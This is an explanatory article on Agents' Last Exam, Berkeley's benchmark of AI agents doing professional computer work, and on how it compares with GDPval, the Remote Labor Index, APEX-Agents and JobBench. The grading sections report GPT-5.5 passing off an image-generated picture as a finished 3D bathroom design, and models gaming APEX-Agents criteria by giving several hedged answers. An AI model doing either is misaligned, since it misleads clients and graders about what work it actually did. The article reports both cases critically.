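# Agents' Last Exam, UC Berkeley's test of AI agents on professional work

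## What an AI agent is and how a benchmark scores one

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests how well AI agents do professional work on a computer. Dawn Song's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in June 2026. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 classes of work, called subdomains. One task is to turn a company's annual filing into a structured financial table, and another is to lay out a circuit board. Anyone can download and run about 150 of the tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent, OpenAI's program Codex running the model GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of these public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Scores have risen quickly since. In late November 2026, the best agent on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped pay for the test, fully completed 45.9% of a revised set of 122 public tasks.

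### Model, harness and agent

A model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5, is a trained system that takes in text (and usually images) and produces text. It cannot open a file or click a button on its own. Other software, usually called the harness, has to do that for it. Codex is a harness, and so is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. A model and a harness working together make an agent.

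*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness sends the model a prompt, a text that includes the user's instruction and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that runs a typed command. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

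The harness carries out every request the model makes. For the annual filing, the first request might be to list the files in a folder, the second to pull the text out of the filing, and the tenth to run a small program the model has just written to fill in the table.

Every model has a context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle at one time. A single job can involve hundreds of tool requests, each of which makes the prompt longer, so the harness also has to shorten the record as it goes. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In the design that Sun and colleagues describe, the harness first clears out old tool results, then has a model summarise the older parts of the job, and cuts text off as a last resort. The model can no longer use details lost in this process, which is one reason why the same model can produce different work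 in two harnesses.

A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's engineers point out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests. In ALE's June 2026 results on the public tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex but 19.1% in another harness, Droid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20.4% in the harness Cursor but only 13.2% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

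Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness, at least among well-built harnesses. Changing the model within one harness (OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant) changed the share of completed tasks by 16.8 percentage points. Their conclusion is probably right as a rule of thumb, but the comparison rests on two models, and a third fits it badly. GPT-5.4 completed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, a gap of more than 13 points, so readers need to know which harness was used to interpret either score.

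Leaderboards often add a third item, the effort setting, which limits how much text the model may produce to work through a problem before it acts. A full label for a score might then be "Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort, in Claude Code".

### Typed commands, screens and virtual machines

Most office work happens in a graphical user interface (GUI), where the user operates windows, menus and buttons with a mouse and keyboard. In the older command-line interface (CLI), the user types a text command, such as one to copy a folder, and the computer responds in text.

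The command line suits a language model because its input and output are both text. A GUI takes more steps. The harness captures a picture of the screen, the model replies with an action and a position, and the harness moves the mouse, then captures another picture to show the model what changed. ALE offers agents 14 desktop actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing, in addition to the command line. Sun and colleagues call an agent that has both a "generalist computer-use agent". They consider this broader than the usual meaning of computer use, which covers only the screen and mouse.

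The agent can choose its own route because the grading is based on the finished work. In a June talk (edited transcript in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, 2026), two of the lead authors, Yiyou Sun and Xinyang Han, described agents that passed some biology tasks without opening the 3D brain viewer a person would use. The agents used typed commands to work with the underlying files instead. According to the talk, today's agents are about 50 times slower with a graphical interface (GUI) than with the command line. The speakers said the test keeps the GUI because much commercial software has an incomplete command line or none, and game companies are unlikely to open up their internals. Graphical software is the main intended tool in 34% of the public tasks.

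Each task runs on a virtual machine, which is a computer that runs as software on a larger physical one. It has its own operating system, disk and screen, and an agent can use it much as a person uses an office PC. The testers can install the professional software a task needs and start every agent from the same state. If an agent damages something, they delete the machine and create a new one. ALE's virtual machines run in Google's cloud. The standard one has four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a decent laptop has, and tasks such as 3D rendering get a machine with a graphics chip.

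### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Different systems attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, so people can compare the results.

For years, benchmark tasks were mostly questions. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2021, has about 16,000 questions on academic subjects, and a program checks each answer against a key. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026), a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes the newer tasks used to test agents. Each one is a whole project, and the model makes tens or hundreds of tool requests through the harness before there is anything to grade.

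At that length, a mistake in the third step can spoil all the later work that depends on it. The agent's own report is also poor evidence that it did the work. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. ALE likewise grades what the agent leaves behind, usually files, mostly by running a program that compares them with an expert's finished work.

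Each task in ALE ends with a grade between 0 and 1, and the authors sum up the grades in two ways:

- The full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. Anything short of a 1 counts as a failure.
- The mean score is the average of all the grades, partial credit included, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and gets grades of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. It earned full credit on one of the four, so its full-pass rate is 25%. Its grades average 0.6, so its mean score is 60. An agent that got 0.6 on all four tasks would have the same mean score but a full-pass rate of zero.

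The mean score can never be lower than the full-pass rate, and for ALE it is usually much higher. In June 2026 the highest mean score on the public tasks was 45.8, for GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, a slimmed-down version of OpenClaw that the ALE team wrote. That agent's full-pass rate was 23.0%. In November the leading full-pass rate was 45.9%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw, which had a mean score of 77.4. A reader who mistook the 45.9% for a mean score would see almost no change since June, although the November agent scored much higher on both measures.

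The tasks had changed too. The original public set has 147 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's now-archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. The best full-pass rate on that set is 38.2%.

Which measure is better depends on the work. A cutting path that drives a machine tool into the workpiece is useless even if the rest of it is good, so the full-pass rate suits that task. A financial table with one wrong cell in fifty may still save an analyst most of a day, but the full-pass rate gives no credit for it. The two November figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon averaged a grade of about 0.58 on the tasks it did not fully complete. It therefore partly finished a good deal of work, though the average doesn't show how much of that work a professional could have used.

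Two cautions apply to both measures. The first is that agents do not behave identically each time, so an agent may fail a task tomorrow that it passes today. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A full-pass rate measures success on a single attempt, or an average over a few, which is a weaker standard than consistent success. Sun and colleagues ran only some of their agents three times because of the expense.

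Small differences in score also call for caution, because with about 150 tasks, each one is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point. In June, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% in Codex and 23.0% in ALE-Claw. That difference comes to one or two tasks, so I would not rank one above the other.

### The Berkeley team and its reasons

Berkeley's Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI) leads the project jointly with the RDI Foundation. Song, a computer scientist, is the paper's senior author, and several hundred other people contributed. Song also co-wrote MMLU, and Song's group built CyberGym (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws in software. Snorkel AI, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute and UniPat AI provided money and computing credits.

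The Berkeley team built ALE because AI systems kept doing well on benchmarks while many professions saw little economic effect. They argue that this gap is largely a problem of evaluation. Developers improve what they can measure. Once a benchmark catches on, the leading laboratories collect training data for it, announce a record and move on to the next. According to the June talk, existing agent benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, which make up about 7% of the US job market. Much of the other 93% is physical work that no software agent could do, but it also includes large parts of finance, law, engineering and management that had no test for developers to aim at.

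The June results are good evidence that the older benchmarks made agents look readier for professional work than they were. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but 23.3% on the 105 ALE tasks that an agent can attempt from the command line alone. The claim that better measurement would close the gap between test results and economic effect is harder to establish. Firms may also be slow to adopt agents because of cost, legal liability or the trouble of reorganising work, and a better benchmark would not remove those obstacles.

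### Why "last"

The name is a borrowing from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult academic questions written by experts. In ALE's case the authors give "last" two meanings. It stands for a threshold of competence: an agent that passes can do the professional work itself, beyond answering questions about it. It also stands for a frontier of difficulty, because the tasks sit at the edge of what current systems can do. (The authors also use "Last-Exam" as the name of the hardest group of public tasks, which is a narrower thing than the whole test.)

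In the talk, the speaker regretted not calling the benchmark "Agent's First Exam", describing it as a first real attempt to test the workflows experts carry out, and certainly not the last.

The two meanings also conflict. A threshold of competence should stay fixed, so that passing means the same thing each year, but a frontier of difficulty moves whenever the models improve. Agents' Last Exam describes a plan to replace part of the public set about every six months and to move towards longer tasks. If the replacements are harder, a score of 50% in 2028 will not mean the same thing as a score of 50% in 2026.

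## Earlier tests of AI on paid work, 2024 to 2026

ALE joined a small group of tests built around work people are paid to do. Most earlier benchmarks were narrower. Question sets such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam measure only what a model knows. The first agent benchmarks consisted of tasks to carry out, but these were short or limited to programming. SWE-bench has about 2,000 tasks in which the agent must repair open-source Python software. OSWorld has about 400 small tasks in desktop programs, each of which takes a person minutes.

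From December 2024, five teams tried to make tests that were closer to a real working day. Their scores are easy to misread because the teams took tasks from different sources and graded them differently.

### A simulated software firm

TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) is set in an imaginary software firm with internal websites for code, shared files, project tracking and chat. Its 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, financial analysis and other office work. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, drawing on O\*NET (the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves), their own experience and suggestions from language models.

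The agent can also message colleagues, each played by a language model with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent has to contact the right finance director to clear up ambiguous questions. Most later tests left out this feature, although asking other people is a large part of office work.

Each task has several checkpoints worth a set number of points. Short programs check most of them, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) handles the ones with no single right answer. Xu and colleagues report the share of tasks completed in full and also a partial score for each task:

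partial score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 8 of 10 points therefore gets 0.4 rather than 0.8. In a later revision of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of twelve models, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it did not complete. Xu and colleagues warn against using the test to judge whether a particular job is in danger of full automation, because it covers only some of each occupation's tasks.

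### Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the duties were digital. Working professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

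A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards.

Other experts in the same occupation rank the work. They see the request and two or more finished pieces, unlabeled. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work beats or ties with the professional's. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

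Some later GDPval results come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation and uses a different scale, Elo points. In this rating system, borrowed from chess, only the gaps between competitors have meaning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. That gap does not measure how often either model would match a professional.

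For the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought jobs that freelancers had already finished. They recruited most of the freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 per sample. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The final set has 240 projects with a combined price of about $144,000. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. Many are visual or musical. One requires a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, and another requires a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

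Three people compare each result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Together those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

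The rate has risen steeply since. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some press reports give a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The 15.8% is consistent with a completed run in which 38 of the 240 projects passed.

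The agents also had much better setups by then. Brand and Burnham report that the original runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. In the July runs, each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and better setups. The models probably account for much of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software.

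### Searching through cluttered files

The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with only the material needed to complete them, whereas office workers usually have to find what they need among other files. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test released in January 2026 by the expert marketplace Mercor, includes this problem. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each, and the test uses the emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides they produced, an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 in each field, that an agent can solve only by searching those files. A typical task takes an experienced professional one to two hours, and 88% of the tasks require only a written reply.

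An LLM judge checks each answer against about four true-or-false criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in January, 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%. The agents were unreliable when Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% all eight times.

By the end of July 2026, the top score on APEX-Agents was 43.5%, for Claude Opus 5, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. By then Mercor had found that the grading criteria checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could improve its chances by giving several answers. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a banker usually chooses between a valuation based on the mean and one based on the median instead of handing in both.

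The revised test of 8 September has 80 tasks per field. Mercor added missing information to the project files so that each task has one correct answer. A new judge gives no credit for a criterion when the agent hedges. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the revised leaderboard with 68.6%. Part of the 25-point increase since July comes from the clearer tasks, which raised scores in general.

In *JobBench* (May 2026), Li, Feng and colleagues test AI agents on the duties that workers most want to hand over. They argue that tests based on economic value treat the agent as a replacement for the worker. In the survey they used, more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each of their duties. The team kept 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and a large total wage bill, then built 130 tasks from the duties with the highest ratings.

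Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In the matching JobBench task, the agent compares water-quality data, federal guidance and surveillance records from several years to identify the communities most at risk. The GDPval task for the same occupation is to edit an article using sources that someone has already gathered. Li and colleagues fairly criticize GDPval for leaving out the tedious part of the work. But JobBench measures only whether the agent does the work correctly, so it doesn't prove that agents would improve people's working lives.

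An LLM judge grades agents' work on JobBench against an average of 35.6 criteria per task. The criteria form chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an agent gets the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. The 130 tasks are split evenly into an easier set and a harder one. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the highest average score on the harder set, 45.9%.

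Epoch AI later ran a similar test based on its own staff's duties, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

### Which work the tests leave out

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well agent benchmarks as a whole match the US labour market. It compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. A language model did the matching on a sample of 10,288 tasks. Human annotators checked 90 of its decisions and agreed with it about 90% of the time.

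The results support the Berkeley team's complaint that agent benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics. Some other fields are just as suited to software agents but have very few tasks:

- Management work is 88% digital and has 1.4% of the benchmark tasks.
- Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%.
- Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and has 0.7%.

Also, most tasks involve gathering information or working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance to each job. Dealing with other people is important in most jobs but almost absent from the benchmarks. The team thinks these imbalances exist largely because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

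The newer tests of paid work only partly fill these gaps. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, but it excludes tasks that require communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that they spent only 47% of their time on core professional work. The rest went on things like meetings, messages, administration and learning, most of which APEX-Agents does not test.

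Sun and colleagues compared earlier benchmarks for the paper that introduced ALE. They sorted each benchmark's contents into ALE's 55 subdomains and counted how many subdomains it covered.

| Benchmark | Subdomains covered, out of 55 | Number of tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 16 | about 200 | Human experts |
| Remote Labor Index | 14 | about 250 | Human evaluators |
| SWE-bench | 5 | about 2,000 | Software tests |
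| OSWorld | 5 | about 400 | Scripts that check the end state |
| ALE | 55 | about 1,500 | Mostly scripts |

Sixteen earlier benchmarks together leave 13 of ALE's 55 subdomains uncovered. ALE is clearly broader than any of them, but the table makes the difference look more exact than it is. ALE defined the subdomains itself, using federal occupation data, and then collected tasks for each one, so it was bound to cover all 55. It also used a language model to help assign the other benchmarks to subdomains. Coverage also depends on which categories are used. GDPval covers 29% of ALE's subdomains but 47.8% of the occupational categories that Wang and colleagues used.

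Subdomain coverage is also a poor guide to the kind of tasks a benchmark contains. MMLU consists entirely of exam questions, yet it covers 26 subdomains on the same map, more than GDPval.

The sizes given for GDPval and ALE aren't directly comparable either, because the GDPval figure counts only public tasks, while the ALE figure includes all its unreleased ones. When all tasks are counted, the two are nearly the same size, and GDPval has more public tasks.

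### Why the percentages cannot be compared

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham listed top scores of 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between those two scores comes from differences between the tests. The tests use different work, and their percentages measure different things.

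Take a market report that an agent has produced. It looks better than the version a professional wrote, but one of the ten figures that matter is wrong. Each test would treat it differently:

- GDPval's graders might prefer it to the professional's version, in which case it counts as a win.
- For the Remote Labor Index, the graders would have to decide whether a client would accept it with the error.
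- Under APEX-Agents' rules, one failed criterion means the whole attempt fails.
- Under JobBench's rules, the report loses the points for the chain that contains the wrong figure and keeps the others.
- In TheAgentCompany, nine points out of ten would give a partial score of 0.45, and the task would not count as complete.

The tests also differ in the score a human professional would be expected to get. On GDPval, a professional compared with another of equal skill would win or tie somewhat more than half the time, since each would sometimes do better work. A score near 50% is therefore close to a professional's level. On a test that requires the agent to meet every criterion, a competent professional should score close to 100%, provided the criteria are fair. GDPval's 74% and the 68.6% on the revised APEX-Agents are therefore not directly comparable, even though the numbers are close.

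The best first result on JobBench and the best result on ALE's revised public set in November were both 45.9%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because JobBench's is an average that includes partial credit and ALE's is a full-pass rate.

How each team selected its tasks also affects the scores. Contributors to APEX-Agents could test draft tasks on leading models and make the tasks harder, which lowered the first scores. Li and colleagues kept a JobBench task only if several agents, over repeated attempts, had together satisfied more than 90% of its rubric items. That rule removed badly written tasks, but also any that were too hard for the agents available at the time.

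Adjusting for task length is unlikely to correct for all these differences. The average task takes a person about two hours on APEX-Agents, seven on GDPval and 29 on the Remote Labor Index, but the Center for AI Safety found in its own results that agents' success did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, while they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The safest comparison is between two agents on the same version of one test, with similar time, tools and budget.

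### What human graders catch and what scripts catch

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each freelance project. They gave them up because a piece of work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They then sorted the faults that human graders had found in about 400 evaluations, and some results had more than one:

- 45.6% were of poor quality.
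- 35.7% were incomplete.
- 17.6% had corrupted or empty files, or files in the wrong format.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

A script could find most of the corrupted files and many of the incomplete ones, such as a video that lasts 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. Poor quality and inconsistency are much harder to define in advance, so a person is most useful for finding those. A person may also notice a problem that no one anticipated when designing the test. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Only someone who opened the actual 3D model could detect the deception, because the model was crude and had no surface textures.

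Human grading also has weaknesses. On GDPval, two experts agreed on which work was better only 71% of the time. Appearance influenced them, as it would influence a client. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results partly because of its layouts, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting more carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. The comparison was also not fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

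Agreement between graders was higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, but this is weak evidence that they could pick out the few good results. Nearly all the work failed, and two graders who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The average evaluation took 11.4 minutes, which is enough to spot an ugly animation but may not be enough to find a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet.

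A script can check every cell of that spreadsheet, applies the same standard to every agent and attempt, and costs almost nothing to rerun. GDPval's method requires nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, and each comparison takes over an hour, so a full evaluation of one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time. That makes it hard to test dozens of agents, as ALE set out to do.

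The main weakness of a script is that it enforces its author's assumptions, including bad ones, so it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Strict pass rules can cause a similar problem even when a language model applies them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday errands, includes a task in which the agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files behind its choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times. In 331 attempts, its only fault was not naming the required files. Most of those answers would have satisfied someone who only wanted a dinner reservation.

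LLM judges have had mixed results. Vidgen and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual criteria, which were short factual statements. The Center for AI Safety gave its judge the harder job of deciding whether a client would accept an entire project. After being tuned on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8%, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge can help compare agents but can't show how much work they can do.

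ALE uses scripts for grading wherever possible. This made a large, repeatable test affordable, but limited it to work that a program can mostly check. Wang and colleagues had traced the gaps in earlier benchmarks to the same preference for easily checked tasks. ALE covers many more professions than those benchmarks, but within each profession it still favours tasks with a definite right answer.

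## How the 1,490 tasks were collected and checked

Sun and colleagues started from the US government's full list of occupations and removed the work that a software agent could not do or a grader could not check. They did not want to rank work by economic weight, unlike OpenAI, which chose GDPval's occupations mainly by their total wages.

### From 1,016 database entries to 55 subdomains

The list is the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification, which divides US jobs into 867 detailed occupations and gives each one a code. The O\*NET database splits some of them into narrower variants and has 1,016 entries. The team worked through the database in four steps:

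1. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the description of each entry, with its typical tasks, activities and software. The model decided whether the work was in scope. Once the team had merged the variants, 117 occupation codes remained.
2. They grouped codes with similar work into 51 subdomains, according to the field, the method and the product of the work. Experts helped to check the borderline cases.
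3. They added four subdomains for newer kinds of digital work that the 2018 classification lacks, using planning documents from bodies such as the National Institutes of Health. They also extended seven of the existing subdomains.
4. They sorted the 55 subdomains into 13 domains, such as engineering and life sciences.

(In the June talk, Sun and colleagues mentioned two added fields, but the paper's more detailed account has four.)

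Work was in scope if it met three conditions: a person can produce its main results at a computer, it takes expertise, and someone can check the results objectively. The first condition excludes physical jobs such as driving, which presumably make up most of the excluded work. The last also excludes desk work whose quality is a matter of opinion. About 13% of the 867 occupations passed the screening, so the "all 55 subdomains" that ALE covers leave out most occupations.

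Sun and colleagues report no error rate for the screening. A small model screened the occupations using written descriptions. The expert review that the paper describes came later, when the team drew the subdomain boundaries, so an occupation that the model dropped by mistake probably stayed out.

A subdomain is much broader than a job. The manufacturing and industrial operations subdomain includes process planners who choose the machines for each part, programmers who write the cutting paths, engineers who balance the assembly line, other engineers who write the control logic and alarms, and quality engineers who set the inspection limits. An occupation can belong to several subdomains if it involves separate kinds of work.

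The team sampled some of the work in 55 groups of jobs, so "55 occupations" is the wrong description of the test. Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), also used it in July, when it described the test as spanning "55 non-physical occupations". A reader could take this to mean that the team had tested agents on 55 whole jobs.

Berkeley RDI claims on its *agenthle-news* mailing-list page, which uses the test's earlier name, Agent-HLE, that the test covers more than 90% of the workflows in non-physical industries. The published counts can't support that figure because they show only that every subdomain has at least one task, not what share of the subdomain's work its tasks represent. With an average of 27 tasks per subdomain, that share is probably small.

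### Three rules for admitting a task

Experts propose tasks, and the team admits those that are representative, complex and verifiable.

A representative task matches current professional practice, including the choice of software. In the paper's example, an architecture expert who turns a flat blueprint into a 3D model would typically use Rhino or SolidWorks, so a task that required AutoCAD for the same job would not be representative.

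A complex task is a whole piece of work, not a single operation. The team would reject "apply a colour filter" in the video editor DaVinci Resolve because it is one local edit. They would accept moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which requires tracking the animal from frame to frame, cutting it out of its background, placing it in the new footage and matching the colours. These steps depend on each other, so a poor cut-out spoils the final picture even if the colours match. In the launch post, Sun and colleagues ask for work that takes an expert days.

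A verifiable task has a result that a program can check or, failing that, a grader can judge against clear criteria. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" is not verifiable because no one can say in advance what the right game looks like. In the accepted version, the agent rebuilds an existing game, mota.exe, in RPG Maker XP. A script can then put both games through the same moves and compare their maps, characters and events.

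The verifiability rule changes the work being tested. A game designer's job includes inventing a game, but the accepted task is to copy one. Several other creative tasks also involve reproducing existing material: making a 3D character repeat the movements in a reference video, placing a bird against a new background to match a reference picture, and transcribing an orchestral recording. Studios need these skills, but the tasks leave out deciding what to make, which is a large part of creative work.

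The requirement that tasks be verifiable conflicts with the requirement that they be realistic, and verifiability seems to take priority. The team redesigns or drops a proposed task if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

The complexity rule looks looser in practice. One task in the paper supplies nine chest X-rays, each with two boxes that different readers drew around a suspected area of collapsed lung. The agent must choose the better box for each X-ray and fill in three tables, which would probably take a radiologist hours at most. The paper's "days or weeks" refers to how long contributors' original projects took, and Sun and colleagues report no measured human times for the finished tasks. Passing a task therefore may not mean that an agent did "weeks of work".

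### How a task gets into the test

A proposal goes through five stages, illustrated here by the public workflow on injection moulding. In injection moulding, a factory forces melted plastic into a mould. Engineers simulate the process beforehand to predict how the plastic will fill the mould, cool and warp.

The team first recruits specialists who routinely do this kind of work, with help from an advisory committee. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said that manufacturing had been absent from earlier benchmarks, and that they got real workflows and data directly from manufacturers.

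In the second stage, the expert uploads a finished project to the test's website. AI tools on the site help the expert to specify five things. For the moulding task, they are:

- the instruction, which is to open a given project, apply the settings, run the simulation and report the results
- the input files, including a model of a mould with four cavities and a list of process settings
- the software, Moldex3D
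- the deliverable, a file with figures such as injection pressure, clamping force, cycle time and weight
- the grading method, which checks mainly whether each figure is within 1% of a hidden reference value

The third stage is a first review in the style of an academic conference. An AI-assisted filter screens out weak submissions, and engineers review the rest. The verdicts run from "major revision" to "strong accept", and a proposal that needs revision goes back to the expert. The speaker in the June talk had renamed "reject" to "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors, and said that quality had stayed high.

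Engineers then turn the proposal into something an agent can run. They prepare a machine with the necessary software, write the grading program and do a trial run. If they find a gap, such as a missing file, the system emails the expert.

In the last stage, a committee of experts checks whether the reference output is correct and whether the instructions contain enough information to reach it. The committee also checks that the grading is neither too strict nor too lenient. For the moulding task, that means deciding whether 1% is a fair margin.

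These checks should catch most broken tasks, but none of the five stages requires a second expert to do the task with only the materials the agent gets. That would be the most direct way to find ambiguous instructions or grading programs that reject good work. It would also show how often a competent professional earns full credit, providing a human baseline that the agents' scores currently lack.

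### What the different counts mean

Published accounts give several sizes for the test, because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 960 | Task workflows, each with one grading program |
| 1,490 | Task instances, or single cases with their own input and reference |
| 960 + 530 | The 1,490 instances by origin: outside submissions and tasks the team commissioned |
| 150 + 1,017 + 323 | The 1,490 instances by status: public, private and awaiting final checks |
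| 5,000 | The team's target |

A workflow can have many instances. The one for machine-tool cutting paths has 18, each with a different workpiece but the same grading program. ALE therefore tests at most 960 kinds of job, with an average of about 1.6 instances of each.

"Agents' Last Exam" reports 960 workflows and 960 outside submissions. The two counts would match if each outside submission became one workflow and every commissioned task were an extra case of one of those workflows. Sun and colleagues do not say whether this happened or whether the match is a coincidence.

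At release, 1,167 tasks were finished and the other 323 (22%) were awaiting checks. Some of the 323 may never qualify, especially since reviewers can't reject a task outright in the first review. Excluding them would make little difference to the benchmark's claim of breadth, because the public set alone has a task for every subdomain.

Counts of the public tasks also vary. The paper gives 150 in its description of the collection and 152 in its results, while the archived leaderboard has 147. The three difficulty tiers add up to 160 because some tasks belong to more than one. The differences are small, but it is still best to compare agents within one list.

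On the project's homepage, Sun and colleagues give the size as "1,500+", which is either 1,490 rounded up or a slightly later count. The 5,000 on the same page is the target for a second phase, which Berkeley RDI announced in July. That phase would also deepen coverage of the existing subdomains, to an average of about 91 tasks each.

### Why most of the tasks are private

Only about one task in ten is public, partly to limit contamination. If a task and its solution are online, they can end up in the next model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to the particular tasks. Either raises the score even if the model is no better at the profession.

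The other reason is that many tasks depend on private data or licensed software, as Sun and colleagues explain on the leaderboard page that Snorkel AI hosts. The team can run these tasks on its own machines but may not be free to share them.

Anyone can download the instructions and input files for the public tasks, but Sun and colleagues release the reference outputs only to people they have manually approved. Applicants must agree not to train models on the data, show it to an agent during a test or pass it on. The team can exclude anyone who breaks these terms from the leaderboard. These restrictions make careless leaks less likely, but a determined developer could still pay an expert to complete the tasks using the open files, then train a model on the results.

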